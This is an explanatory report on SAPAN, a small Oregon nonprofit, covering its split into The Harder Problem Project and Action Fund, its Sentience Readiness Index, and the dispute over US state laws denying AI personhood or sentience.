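# SAPAN, the Sentient AI Protection and Advocacy Network, and its campaign for AI welfare policy

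## SAPAN's founding, split and finances

The Sentient AI Protection and Advocacy Network (SAPAN) is a small nonprofit in the Portland area of Oregon. It asks governments and AI companies to prepare for the possibility that some AI systems could feel. Tony Rost, a technology executive, started it around the turn of 2024 and has run it ever since, part-time and, he says, without pay. Around the end of 2025 he divided the work between The Harder Problem Project, an educational charity, and The Harder Problem Action Fund, which lobbies and tracks bills. Both names refer to "the hard problem", the philosopher David Chalmers's term for the puzzle of why physical processes give rise to experience. Most of the public facts about SAPAN come from forum posts, a funding request and articles that Rost wrote. Government records and a commercial database confirm a few of them.

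SAPAN does not claim that any existing AI system is sentient, and its programme would be the same if none were. "We don't claim current systems are sentient," Rost wrote in late 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to direct money and effort to where they do the most good. In a 2026 funding request on Manifund, a website where projects ask donors for grants, he said that the Project takes no position on the question. He goes a little further towards the sceptics in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), his essay in *The Regulatory Review* against state laws on AI consciousness, where he writes that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory.

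### Terms

Consciousness means having any subjective experience. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and suffering. A creature that saw colours and heard sounds but never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious but not sentient. Rost (2026) takes this distinction from the philosopher Jonathan Birch in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, a paper that scores 31 jurisdictions on their preparedness. Rost writes "consciousness" when discussing the science and "sentience" when discussing what governments should do, because claims to protection usually rest on the capacity to suffer.

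That is a claim to moral status, which a being has if its interests matter morally for their own sake. For example, kicking a dog wrongs the dog, while scratching a car wrongs the car's owner. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status. Rost cites Ladak, who holds that sentience is enough but may not be necessary, and Danaher, who would judge by behaviour, so that a robot that behaves like a being with moral status should get a comparable status. AI welfare refers to the interests that AI systems may have, and to the study and policy of protecting them. AI companies often call it "model welfare".

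Legal personhood, unlike consciousness, is a status granted by law, which recognizes an entity as able to hold rights and duties. It does not depend on the capacity to feel pain, since corporations have it and dogs do not. A legislature can decide by vote what counts as a legal person, but its vote cannot change whether a system is conscious. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a forum post about the state bills, bases its argument on this difference. It calls a declaration that AI cannot be conscious "especially unwise" because lawmakers cannot resolve that question, and it treats personhood as a harder matter with possible benefits and drawbacks.

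### Founding

Rost says he spent two decades as a technology executive before he turned to AI welfare. He still works in technology, and says on Manifund that he leads more than 150 people across six countries at a technology services firm.

He also cites a role in Oregon confirmed by the state Senate, and for this one official records exist. A roster attached to Porter (2025), in *Legislative Review of Executive Appointments*, shows that the governor appointed Anthony "Tony" Rost to the Workforce and Talent Development Board for a term from 25 May 2018 to 24 May 2021, and that seats on this board require Senate confirmation. The Oregon Legislature's *Executive Appointments Board Roster* (2019) gives the same dates. The board has between 30 and 35 members, most of them from business. It helps the governor plan job training, recommends how to distribute employment funds and advises the state's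 Employment Department. Rost's author note in The Regulatory Review describes him as a former "Senate-confirmed advisor on technology", which is generous for a seat on a workforce board. The description in his forum post, "technology/workforce policy", is closer.

In Rost's account of SAPAN's origins, when AI began to accelerate, he assumed that lawyers, advocates and working groups were already preparing for the harder questions. He looked for them and "found almost nothing". Worse, in his view, many people thought such work was premature and that governance should wait. He connects his reaction to fostering young children who have experienced abuse and neglect, which he says taught him to protect first, without waiting for complete information.

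Nobody can check this recollection of a search, but it is plausible if "nothing" refers to policy organisations. As late as May 2025, a grantmaker wrote in *Digital sentience funding opportunities* that "only a few dozen people", including researchers, were working full-time on questions about sentience in digital systems. Academic work did exist, however. For example, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues published a long assessment of AI systems against scientific theories of consciousness in 2023, and Rost's own paper relies on it heavily.

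Rost says on the forum that he started SAPAN in "late 2023", but on Manifund that he founded it in January 2024. Cause IQ's *Sentient Ai Protection and Advocacy Network (SAPAN)*, an entry in a commercial database of US nonprofits, lists an organisation formed in 2024 in Beaverton, near Portland, under the tax number 99-0606146. This supports the second date for the legal entity, though the entry gives only the year. Rost probably began the work in late 2023 and formed the organisation soon afterwards. Its first product was the Artificial Welfare Index, a rating of 30 governments.

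### The split into two organisations

SAPAN registered as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Such a charity pays no income tax on its donations, and its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it may not support or oppose political candidates, and lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of its activities. It may still run nonpartisan voter registration, hold public forums and publish voter guides, activities that the House Ways and Means Committee (2023) listed in a request for public comment on tax-exempt groups.

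The law doesn't define "substantial" as a fixed amount, but charities can choose to be judged by a spending test instead. Under this test, a small charity may spend up to 20 per cent of its yearly spending on lobbying, and at most a quarter of that amount on urging the public to press legislators. On a budget of $50,000, the limits would be $10,000 and $2,500. Paying someone to ask a legislator to vote against a particular bill counts towards the limit, but teaching journalists about theories of consciousness does not. Groups under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit as long as the lobbying serves their social purpose, but their donors generally get no tax deduction.

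The Harder Problem Action Fund's *A governance window for AI welfare in the EU AI Act* describes the Fund as tracking legislation, lobbying and mobilising people around specific opportunities, including a campaign aimed at the European Union's AI law. The Project does the educational work. It translates consciousness science for professionals, maintains the Sentience Readiness Index, which scores 31 jurisdictions, and supplies resources to journalists, clinicians and researchers. Rost says on Manifund that the two have separate strategies, finances and operations.

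He gives no reason there for the split. Tax law is an obvious possible reason, but it may not be the whole explanation, because the spending test counts money but not volunteers' hours, and SAPAN ran on volunteer work. SAPAN may also have expected teachers and reporters to use a guide more readily if it came from an educational body than from a lobby group, but this is a guess.

The educational side, The Harder Problem Project, kept the original legal entity, which was registered as a "Protection and Advocacy Network". The tax number Rost gives for the project on Manifund is the same one Cause IQ lists for SAPAN. The project now leaves advocacy to its sister organization.

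The Harder Problem Action Fund's legal form is less clear, because it describes itself only as "an advocacy organization". Rost assured donors that a grant would pay for "only the 501(c)(3) educational entity", which suggests that the Fund has some other status. It may be a 501(c)(4), the usual choice for a group that lobbies. Donors who plan to deduct a gift to the Fund may want to ask about its status first.

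The name most likely changed in the last weeks of 2025. Rost introduced himself as executive director of SAPAN in the forum's open thread for October to December 2025. The Project's media guide uses the new name and has the digits 121325 in its file name, presumably for 13 December 2025. By March 2026 he gave The Harder Problem Project as his affiliation on his paper about the index, and in June The Regulatory Review identified him as executive director of "The Harder Problem". A file name is weak evidence, however, and the legal separation may have happened before or after the name change.

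In March 2026, Cause IQ's directory page *Portland, OR civil rights and social justice advocates* still listed the charity under its old name, SAPAN, and the database's entry for the organisation gives sapan.ai as its website. The data may simply be out of date. An inconsistency on the directory page is also a reason for caution, since the summary includes SAPAN among the "large organizations" that drive employment in the sector, but SAPAN's row has no employee figure.

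### Money

Rost wrote on Manifund that "everything we've built has been through donated labor". He says that he has drawn no pay since the founding and that the organisation has "a modest pool of small donors", half of whom give monthly. His paper on the index declares no funding.

Tax filings indicate that SAPAN's income is low, but only Rost's word supports the claims that its director is unpaid and its donors are small. According to Cause IQ, the charity files Form 990-N, an electronic postcard that confirms little more than that the organisation still exists and is still small. *Open Progress*, a page in ProPublica's archive of nonprofit filings, puts the income limit for using this form at $50,000 a year, though the tax authority allows new organisations somewhat more. The form doesn't include revenue, spending or salaries, so Cause IQ has no figures for them.

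In 2026 he tried to change the arrangement by requesting $48,600 on Manifund for six months (rounded to $49,000 on the page). Of that, $35,100 would pay Rost for 15 hours a week at $90 an hour, which he calls a standard consulting rate for nonprofits and well below private-sector rates. Another $10,000 would hire a research contractor for at least 100 hours to interview 15 to 20 mental health professionals about what they encounter in practice and help write a guide for them. Travel would take $2,000 and running costs $1,500.

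Rost also set a minimum of $25,000, which would pay him for four months. At the same hours and rate, his pay would come to about $23,400, nearly all of the smaller grant. There would be no contractor and no interviews, and the guide for clinicians would rest on desk research. This would leave out the step Rost proposed to address a risk he names, that the materials "may miss what clinicians actually need." He says the project could also fail if public interest fades or if companies such as Anthropic handle public-facing work themselves.

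It is unclear whether donors met even the minimum. The full request would have brought in about as much in six months as a postcard filer may normally receive in a year. Rost's stated fallback was to wind down responsibly or carry on as a volunteer.

### Advisers, volunteers and materials

The Project has a Science Advisory Board of 12 members. Rost describes them on Manifund as researchers in consciousness science, AI ethics and animal welfare, and says that their affiliation "signals expert validation that this gap needs filling". Membership suggests some support, but advisory board members may work regularly or only lend their names. The only specific task on record is for the index. Rost reports that the board and outside consultants gave input when he reviewed scores generated by language models. None of the board's members scored countries independently.

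Rost names one adviser, Jeff Sebo, a prominent philosopher at New York University. When another forum user asked about his contact with Eleos AI, a research group on AI welfare, Rost replied, "Jeff Sebo and others advise on our Science Advisory Board." Rost's statement is the only source used here for Sebo's role in SAPAN. *Jeff Sebo CV* (Sebo, 2026) lists posts in environmental studies, law, bioethics and philosophy, and the biography on LawAI's *Jeff Sebo* page adds that he directs the university's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy and wrote *The Moral Circle*. Sebo also co-wrote several works that Rost's paper cites as grounds for acting early, so his presence on the board does not show support from outside the field.

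Below board level, the organisations depend on volunteers. The Action Fund has advertised for writers to work remotely for an hour or two a week, drafting analyses of bills and scorecards on legislators. It asks them to follow a "non-inflammatory style guide".

The Project offers a small set of free educational materials. The main one is the 2025 Media Guide, a 20-page document with advice on wording, case studies and editorial frameworks for journalists who cover AI consciousness. There are also discussion guides for teachers at four levels, from elementary school to university, and the website has resource pages for healthcare, journalism, education and research. With full funding, Rost planned to add a new edition of the media guide, a one-page card for reporters on deadline that lists phrases to avoid and experts to call, the guide for clinicians, and three school lessons with slides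 and handouts.

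## The case for preparing early, and the indexes that grade governments

SAPAN gives four reasons why governments should prepare now for sentient AI, even though it may never exist. First, many experts see a real chance that AI systems will have experiences within a decade or so. Second, when people have been wrong about who can suffer, they have mostly failed to recognize suffering that was there. Third, it takes years to set up committees, pass laws and train professionals. Fourth, little will be lost by preparing if AI never becomes sentient, but if it does, an unprepared society could allow suffering on an enormous scale.

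The case for preparing early holds even if AI sentience is unlikely. Rost wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that having frameworks ready early is "obviously preferable to improvising under pressure".

Roughly, preparing early is worthwhile if p × r × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that sentient AI arrives, L is the harm it would suffer in an unprepared society, r is the share of that harm that preparation would prevent, and C is the cost of preparing. If p is 10 per cent and r is 1 per cent, for example, it is worth spending up to a thousandth of L. Rost argues in his paper on the Sentience Readiness Index (SRI) that p is not tiny, that L could be vast and that C is small. He says much less about r, which may be the argument's weakest point because nobody knows yet which preparations would help.

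### How likely AI researchers think it is

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey supporting the first step, conducted in May 2024 with 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. Jeff Sebo, whom Rost names as an adviser, proposed the study. Subjective experience was defined as having a point of view of one's own, through perceptions such as sights and sounds or feelings such as pleasure and pain. The researchers' median estimates of the chance that an AI system with subjective experience exists were 1 per cent for 2024, 25 per cent for 2034 and 70 per cent for 2100.

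Those medians come from 265 researchers, because most of the others got a different version of the question. The 265 had to name the years by which such a system would be 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely, and their median answers were 2030, 2050 and 2100. They couldn't answer "never", which may have made the dates too early.

The researchers disagreed widely. For 2034, a quarter gave 5 per cent or less and another quarter gave 60 per cent or more. Only 6.2 per cent of those who received the invitation took part, but the emails didn't reveal the topic, so the sample probably isn't full of people with a special interest in machine consciousness. The respondents are experts in machine learning, not consciousness. Dreksler and colleagues consider the forecasts more useful as a guide to current attitudes than as predictions.

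For SAPAN's purposes, 25 per cent is probably too high, because the question was about consciousness in general and SAPAN's case depends on sentience. The survey warns that people may be more sceptical when a question stresses pleasure and pain. Even so, three quarters of the researchers gave a probability of at least 5 per cent for 2034, which is high enough to justify the first step.

In the same survey, the researchers gave a median of 65 per cent when asked how confident they would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. SAPAN can accept this figure because preparing is a smaller step than granting moral consideration, but the figure suggests that many AI researchers would not act on a low probability.

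Rost also reports, too strongly, that researchers and the public support welfare protections for potentially sentient AI and want safeguards early. Although 68 per cent of the researchers and 85 per cent of the public wanted developers to start on safeguards now, the question left out what the risks were and who faced them. Both groups were divided on whether to protect the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience for the systems' own sake.

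### Past mistakes and the cost of waiting

To support the second step, Rost lists infants, animals and "entire human populations", and says the mistake each time was to underestimate who could suffer. On Manifund he mentions slavery, factory farming and the time when doctors did not accept that infants feel pain.

*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) describes a case that fits the pattern. Kate Bainbridge was 26 when inflammation of the brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. Her clinicians presumed she was unconscious and never explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again using a keyboard, she described how frightening the treatment had been and how she had held her breath to escape the pain.

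These were terrible errors, but the list is selective. The victims were all humans or other animals, with bodies and nervous systems that gave observers good reason to suspect pain. A language model has neither, and it learns from human writing, so it can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any. People also see sentience where there is none. Rost cites a survey in which one in five US adults said some AI systems are already sentient. He also cites the 2023 assessment by Butlin and colleagues, which found no strong candidate for consciousness among current systems. If that assessment is right, those adults are probably wrong. Past errors are a good reason to take the question of AI sentience seriously, but we can't infer from them whether people will underestimate or overestimate it.

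The third step relies on the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge. While a technology is new, governments can shape it easily but don't know what rules it needs. By the time they know, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. Rost takes this as a reason to start now, while AI designs are still changing.

The dilemma also counts against Rost, because anyone who writes rules early has to do so without knowing enough. The best answer is to build institutions that can adapt, such as a standing committee or a profession that knows the science, and to leave detailed rules for later. Rost's main example is Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which created a committee to examine how government policy affects sentient animals. According to his forum post, SAPAN also drafts model legislation, which is harder to defend on these grounds.

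Rost cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as evidence that institutions take a long time. Governments set it up in 1988, and he notes that effective climate policy is still developing nearly four decades later. The example does show how slow such work can be, but it also shows that an institution can exist early without bringing effective policy, which is again the problem with r.

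Rost calls unneeded preparation cheap but gives no cost estimate. He argues that much of it would be useful anyway, because flexible institutions and good research help with any new technology. That's reasonable, although governments could pay for those things without mentioning AI sentience. He also compares the experts' probabilities with those that justify preparing for pandemics. But pandemics have happened many times, while the figures for AI experience are opinions about something no one knows how to detect.

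### Birch's precautionary standard

Jonathan Birch's framework is meant for decisions under this kind of uncertainty. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if there is evidence of a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. Birch considers it reckless or negligent to make decisions that put a candidate at risk of suffering without asking what precautions would be proportionate. He wants informed and inclusive democratic processes, such as citizens' panels, to decide which precautions are proportionate and to revisit those decisions as evidence changes.

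Rost states the standard more loosely than Birch. He says society should build the capacity to respond when the best science "cannot rule out sentience". This would set a much lower bar, because science can't rule out sentience in very many things, including plants on some views. If Butlin and colleagues are right about current systems, Birch's duties toward candidates may not apply to any AI system yet, though Rost notes that other researchers disagree with Butlin and colleagues.

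Another part of the book supports SAPAN's case better, but Rost's paper doesn't use it. Under Birch's run-ahead principle, regulation of sentient AI should always be stricter than current technology alone would justify, to allow for credible future developments. Birch also suggests licences, with a code of good practice attached, for companies whose work creates even a small risk of producing a sentience candidate. He offers these as proposals for public debate. They would support early preparation even if no present system felt anything.

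### The Artificial Welfare Index

SAPAN first tried to measure preparation with the Artificial Welfare Index (AWI), which Rost describes only as "benchmarking 30 governments on recognition, governance, and legal frameworks". He doesn't define these three headings, but "recognition" presumably means whether a government acknowledges that AI could be sentient. Outside SAPAN's own websites, there seems to be no public account of the AWI's criteria, grades or number of editions, and no evidence that it rated AI companies. This report therefore can't include any government's results.

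Rost's later paper calls the SRI "to our knowledge" the first instrument to measure readiness for AI as a possible moral patient, meaning a being with moral status. This claim is puzzling because his own organisation had already produced the AWI. The paper compares the SRI with six other AI indexes, none of which covers sentience, but leaves out the AWI. Rost may regard the AWI as an early version of the SRI, since they cover 30 and 31 jurisdictions. Or he may think the AWI measured only what governments had done, while the SRI also looks at professions and public debate. Either reading would make "first" defensible, but the paper should have mentioned the AWI and explained the difference.

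### How the Sentience Readiness Index works

The SRI passed to The Harder Problem Project when SAPAN split. It scores 30 countries and the European Union from 0 to 100, based on conditions in December 2025. Each score is a weighted average of six categories.

| Category | Weight | What it covers | UK score | Average of all 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy environment | 20% | Laws and rules that could accommodate claims about AI's moral status | 55 | 38.2 |
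| Institutional engagement | 15% | Work on AI sentience by government, researchers and civil society | 35 | 20.4 |
| Research environment | 15% | Academic capacity to study consciousness, including in AI | 70 | 50.2 |
| Professional readiness | 20% | Preparation in healthcare, law, media and technology | 20 | 16.5 |
| Public discourse | 15% | Quality and depth of public discussion | 40 | 24.1 |
| Adaptive capacity | 15% | Ability of institutions to deal with new problems | 75 | 49.9 |

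Rost gives policy and professional readiness the most weight because he thinks action is most directly needed there. Each category has smaller parts. Policy, for instance, has four, worth 25 points each: whether legal definitions are flexible, whether a policy framework exists, whether regulators are open to the question, and whether laws close the question off in advance ("foreclosure status").

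Language models did the first round of scoring. Rost gave them the scoring rules and information about each jurisdiction, and ran the process several times. The results then went through rounds of review, with input from the advisory board, until the scores and the models' reasons stopped changing. Rost doesn't name the models, although he says a different version could give different scores.

The totals fall into five tiers: Unprepared (0–19), Minimally Prepared (20–39), Partially Prepared (40–59), Moderately Prepared (60–79) and Well Prepared (80–100).

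### Results

The United Kingdom came first with 49, followed by the European Union with 46.75 and the United States with 45.25. The average score was 33. Eight jurisdictions were Partially Prepared, the highest rating any received. Another 21 were Minimally Prepared, and Russia (16.30) and Turkey (14.25) were Unprepared.

Professional readiness had the lowest average. One of the gaps Rost lists is guidance for therapists whose patients grieve when a company shuts down or changes an AI companion. He calls this category "universally" the weakest and research "universally" the strongest, but his own table shows research highest in only 12 of the 31 jurisdictions and professional readiness lowest in 20. In Germany, professional readiness scored 30 and institutional engagement 22. Research did score higher than professional readiness in every jurisdiction.

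The totals have a more serious problem, because many of them don't match the categories. The UK's published scores give:

0.20 × 55 + 0.15 × 35 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.20 × 20 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.15 × 75 = 48.0

The reported total is 49.00. Rost says he rounded the category scores for publication but calculated the totals from unrounded scores, and that this typically makes a difference of less than 2 points. But rounding to the nearest whole number changes each category score by at most half a point, so it can't change their weighted average by more than that. Of the 31 totals, 15 are off by more than half a point, which rounding can't explain.

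Sweden has the largest mismatch. Its category scores give a total of 33.0, but the reported total is 36.25. Its research score may contain a typing error, since 60 instead of the printed 40 would bring the total to 36.0. However, the paper's average for the research category also uses 40. The totals and category scores may come from different rounds of scoring, but this is a guess.

Most of these gaps are small, but they affect the rankings. Recalculating the totals from the published categories moves Japan ahead of the United States into third place, drops Sweden from 13th to 17th, and puts France just below the cutoff for Partially Prepared. The top two and bottom two keep their places.

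### How far to trust the scores

The scores also changed from run to run. For the 15 jurisdictions with at least three runs, the standard deviation, which measures how far results spread around their average, averaged 4.39 points. The other 16 jurisdictions had too few runs to be included. The Netherlands' scores ranged from 30.4 to 50.3. Its highest score was higher than the UK's published score, but its own published score of 32.35 ranks it 19th.

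Rost admits that this is a limitation and advises readers to rely on the tiers and treat small differences in rank with caution. But the tiers can be unreliable too. He says the United States kept its tier in every run, yet its scores ranged from 38.5 to 50.3, which crosses the tier boundary at 40. His main finding is better supported, because Moderately Prepared starts at 60 and none of the ranges he reports goes above 50.4.

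The index may not measure readiness for sentience in particular. Mexico has the highest policy score, 62, which Rost credits to its AI governance bills and a proposed constitutional amendment to let Congress regulate AI, but he doesn't say that any of them deals with sentience. China scores well on institutional engagement because of its AI ethics committees, which he says focus on security, competitiveness and social stability. Half of the research score is for research freedom, which a country could have without anyone there studying consciousness. The Netherlands gets 15 for policy and the EU gets 55, even though the EU's AI law applies in the Netherlands.

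In the paper, Rost answers the objection that measuring readiness is premature with the argument for early preparation set out above. He accepts that the index contains contested value judgements, but replies that every index does, and that he has published his weights and tested others. When he moved the two largest weights by five points, the ranking stayed almost the same, with a correlation above 0.99 (1 would mean an identical order). Equal weights gave 0.995. An extreme scheme, with 30 per cent each for research and adaptive capacity and 10 per cent for each other category, still gave 0.957, although ten jurisdictions changed tier.

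The choice of weights therefore has little effect on the ranking. The scores could still be wrong, since wrong scores can also produce a stable ranking. A stable ranking is also expected because the six categories rise and fall together, with a single common factor accounting for 70.7 per cent of their variation. Rost suggests that this is a general "readiness factor". It could also reflect a tendency in the language models to rate rich democracies highly in every category, whatever their actual readiness. High-income jurisdictions averaged 37.35 and lower-middle-income ones 22.38, which fits both explanations.

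The third objection is that scoring by language models isn't real expert assessment. Rost cites one study in which strong models agreed with human judgements more than 80 per cent of the time, and another in which ChatGPT labelled text better than trained crowd-workers. Labelling text is very different from judging whether Indonesia's doctors are ready for questions about AI sentience. Rost accepts that the method is only a first step. No independent raters scored the jurisdictions blind (without seeing the models' scores or each other's), so the results have no standard measure of reliability. He plans blind scoring for the next edition.

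Rost also discloses that he directs the organisation that made the index. His role matters most for professional readiness, where the index shows the largest gap, because the Project produces guides for journalists and clinicians and has asked donors to pay for more. Other raters might well find the same gap, since few professions have had any reason to prepare. Rost has published the scores and the scoring rules, so they could check the result.

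## The dispute over laws that declare AI non-sentient

The policy score in the Sentience Readiness Index depends partly on whether a jurisdiction's laws close off the question of AI sentience in advance. Several US states have passed or considered laws that might do so. Rost has argued against them in print, and the Action Fund tracks such bills. In *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, Alexander and Caviola (2026) call them "exclusion bills" and count 12 states that have introduced one since 2022.

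The phrase "laws that declare AI non-sentient" covers two kinds of provision. One bans legal personhood, so courts and officials cannot give AI systems rights and duties. The other makes a claim about AI systems themselves, that they are not sentient. Some bills contain both, but no state seems to have enacted a declaration of non-sentience, and the laws now in force deal only with personhood.

### What the laws and bills provide

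Idaho passed the first ban on AI personhood in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". AI was close to an afterthought in the bill. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, a law review article on the Idaho and Utah statutes, reports that the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, took up the issue because the farm industry was worried about animal rights. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals", which include humans, and she replaced it within a week. Her main example involving machines was a planned robot brothel in Texas. She said the robots there were about to get workers' rights, which Liebman says misdescribed the law.

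Utah followed in 2024 with a law under which a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI and ten other categories, including weather and atmospheric gases. The law binds courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature. It denies AI the rights and duties of a corporation as well as those of a human.

North Dakota's bill began as a ban on AI personhood, but according to Liebman, legislators removed the prohibition and passed a general definition of "person" for reading the state's statutes. North Dakota usually appears on lists of bans too. Liebman's account is more precise than Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023), which reported that a bill banning AI personhood had become law there. Tennessee's new law also defines "person". Under the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025),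 the word includes a corporation but not artificial intelligence, an algorithm, a program or any type of machine. A definition like this governs how judges read a word in the code, but it doesn't obviously stop them from recognising a right under judge-made law.

The Ohio and Missouri bills go much further. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the Ohio legislature's official summary, states that the bill "declares AI systems to be nonsentient entities for all legal purposes" and bars anyone from considering them to possess "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* summary uses nearly the same words for that state's AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act. The act's sponsor had already proposed the idea in 2025, according to the House's *HB 1462* summary.

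| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bars personhood | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" | Became law in April 2023 |
| Utah | Bars personhood | Governor signed it in March 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the definition of "person" | Became law in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Bars personhood | House passed it in March 2026; not law by September |
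| Ohio | Declares AI non-sentient and bars personhood | Not law by September 2026 |
| Missouri | Declares AI non-sentient and bars personhood | Not law by September 2026 |
| Wisconsin | Declares AI non-sentient and bars personhood | Not law by September 2026 |
| Washington, South Carolina | Bar personhood | Not law by September 2026 |

The September dates come from Alexander and Caviola, who list four enacted laws. None of the other bills seems to have passed since. Ohio's bill will lapse if legislators don't pass it before their two-year session closes at the end of 2026.

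Rost's June 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review leaves out Wisconsin and counts "at least nine" states, which is compatible with 12. It also lists Tennessee's bill as pending, although the bill had become law more than a month earlier. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, records that it became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April, while the law firm Orrick dates it to 23 April.

His other mistake affects the argument. He writes that "the statutory language in nine states" leaves no room for uncertainty about whether AI systems feel anything, but the Idaho and Utah statutes don't mention feelings. He calls Oklahoma's measure an "AI consciousness bill", while Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* describes a ban on personhood. His criticism of legislators for deciding a scientific question fits Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin well but fits the enacted laws badly.

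### The sponsors' case

The best argument for these bills is that they would keep companies liable for harm done by their AI systems. If the law treated an AI agent as a person, a company whose agent ruined a customer could blame the agent, and the customer would be left with a claim against a program that owns nothing. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, said he wanted to act early so that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told Straight Arrow News that people who build a program with legal personhood might be able to argue that they aren't responsible for what it does. He also thought other problems were more pressing, such as whether the law should treat a chatbot as a product or a service.

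Ohio's bill would void any attempt to make an AI system liable and make its user or owner responsible. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, said courts must be able to say a human was at fault, "not some machine that somebody hid behind" (Evans, 2025, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, backs the bill for the same reason.

The bans on property, company office and marriage make sense on similar grounds. An AI system that owned assets could keep them from people with claims against its owner, and one that served as a company director could make decisions for which no human was accountable. One that married could make medical and financial decisions for its spouse. These scenarios are plausible. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites companies that appointed robots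 as chief executives and a candidate in Wyoming who tried to run a chatbot for office. It also cites deaths linked to AI companions, but their connection to such laws is weak. As *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* points out, denying personhood to a chatbot is unlikely to stop a child from becoming attached to it.

Some sponsors have a religious reason as well. Claggett appeals to *imago dei*, the doctrine that humans are made in God's image, and says AI will "forever and always be non-sentient". If he is right, no experiment could change the answer, so there is no reason to wait for more evidence.

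Support for the early laws split by party. By Liebman's count, Republicans voted 162 to 5 for the Idaho and Utah laws, and Democrats voted 34 to 3 against them. But the Tennessee House passed its bill 93 to 2 and the Oklahoma House passed its bill 94 to 2, which means many Democrats must have voted in favour. Concern about liability probably appeals to more people than opposition to animal rights does.

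Ohio's bill would hold developers liable for defects, but not for a user's misuse unless someone proved negligence or a design defect. Strohacker says a plaintiff could hold a parent company liable only by showing, for example, that it had deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to escape damages. Despite these limits, the industry group TechNet opposes the bill, calling its liability rules "an existential risk" for developers and its definition of AI too broad. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, thinks the bill is commendable but agrees that the definition is too broad, saying it would cover spellcheck.

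None of the liability rules depends on the declaration of non-sentience, so users, owners and developers would be exactly as liable if legislators deleted it.

A defender could reply that "for all legal purposes" makes the declaration a legal fiction, like treating a company as a person, rather than a scientific claim. That's a fair reading of the text, though Claggett plainly believes that AI is not sentient. Even a legal fiction could do damage, because if good evidence of AI suffering appeared, a state official might have to ignore it until the legislature changed the law.

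### Rost's objection and his remedies

Rost accepts the concern about liability and agrees that companies could use claims about AI's moral status to resist regulation. In The Regulatory Review, he objects that the bills are categorical and contain "no capacity for self-correction", since they wouldn't require anyone to check whether their declarations are right. He mentions research that Anthropic published in April 2026 on emotion-like structures inside its model, which the company says affect the model's behaviour. The researchers cautioned that the findings don't show whether the model feels anything, and Rost argues that the laws leave no room for such uncertainty.

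He goes too far in saying that every such law closes the question "permanently", since these are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal. The more realistic worry is that legislatures will neglect the question, because they have little reason to revisit a law that has no visible victims. An AI system can't vote, and no one would have to take its complaints to a representative seriously.

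Rost proposes two fixes. The first is a sunset clause, under which a law expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. He suggests ten years for Oklahoma's bill, so that the ban would apply now but legislators would have to reconsider it. The second is a trigger clause requiring the legislature to review the ban if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that understanding of AI cognition had materially changed.

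With a ten-year limit, a law passed in 2026 would not expire until 2036, two years after the 2034 date in the survey of AI researchers. A trigger could work faster, but someone would have to commission the assessment, and people could argue for years about what counts as a material change. Legislators could also complete either kind of review and leave the law unchanged. A sunset clause covering the whole Ohio bill could let its liability rules expire too. It would be better to attach the clause to the declaration alone, or to leave the declaration out.

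Rost offers Britain's committee on animal sentience as a model, saying Parliament created it "rather than legislating which species qualify". This is wrong, because the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act lists the animals it covers (vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses, and decapods such as crabs) and lets ministers add other invertebrates by regulation. The actual Act may be a better precedent for him, since it combines a definite rule with an easy way to extend it.

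Rost cites the Dickey Amendment of 1996 as a historical warning. In it, Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using certain funds to "advocate or promote gun control". The amendment didn't ban research on gun violence, but Rost reports that funding for it fell by 96 per cent and stayed low for 24 years. He infers that a law that forbids very little can still lead institutions to avoid work it allows.

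Rost admits that "the mechanism differs", and the difference is large. Congress controlled the CDC's budget, so the agency had good reason to be nervous. The state bills don't affect research funding, and a state such as Idaho has little power over the companies and private donors that pay for work on AI consciousness. The analogy is more plausible for bodies that depend on a state legislature, such as public universities and state health agencies. Idaho's law has been in force for more than four years, long enough for some effect to show, but Rost gives no example of anyone there dropping a project because of it.

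The essay is also in tension with his paper on the index. In the essay, he says researchers put the odds of AI experience within a decade at 25 to 30 per cent, and writes, "These are not numbers that demand precautionary governance." In the paper three months earlier, he had compared the experts' odds to those that justify preparing for pandemics.

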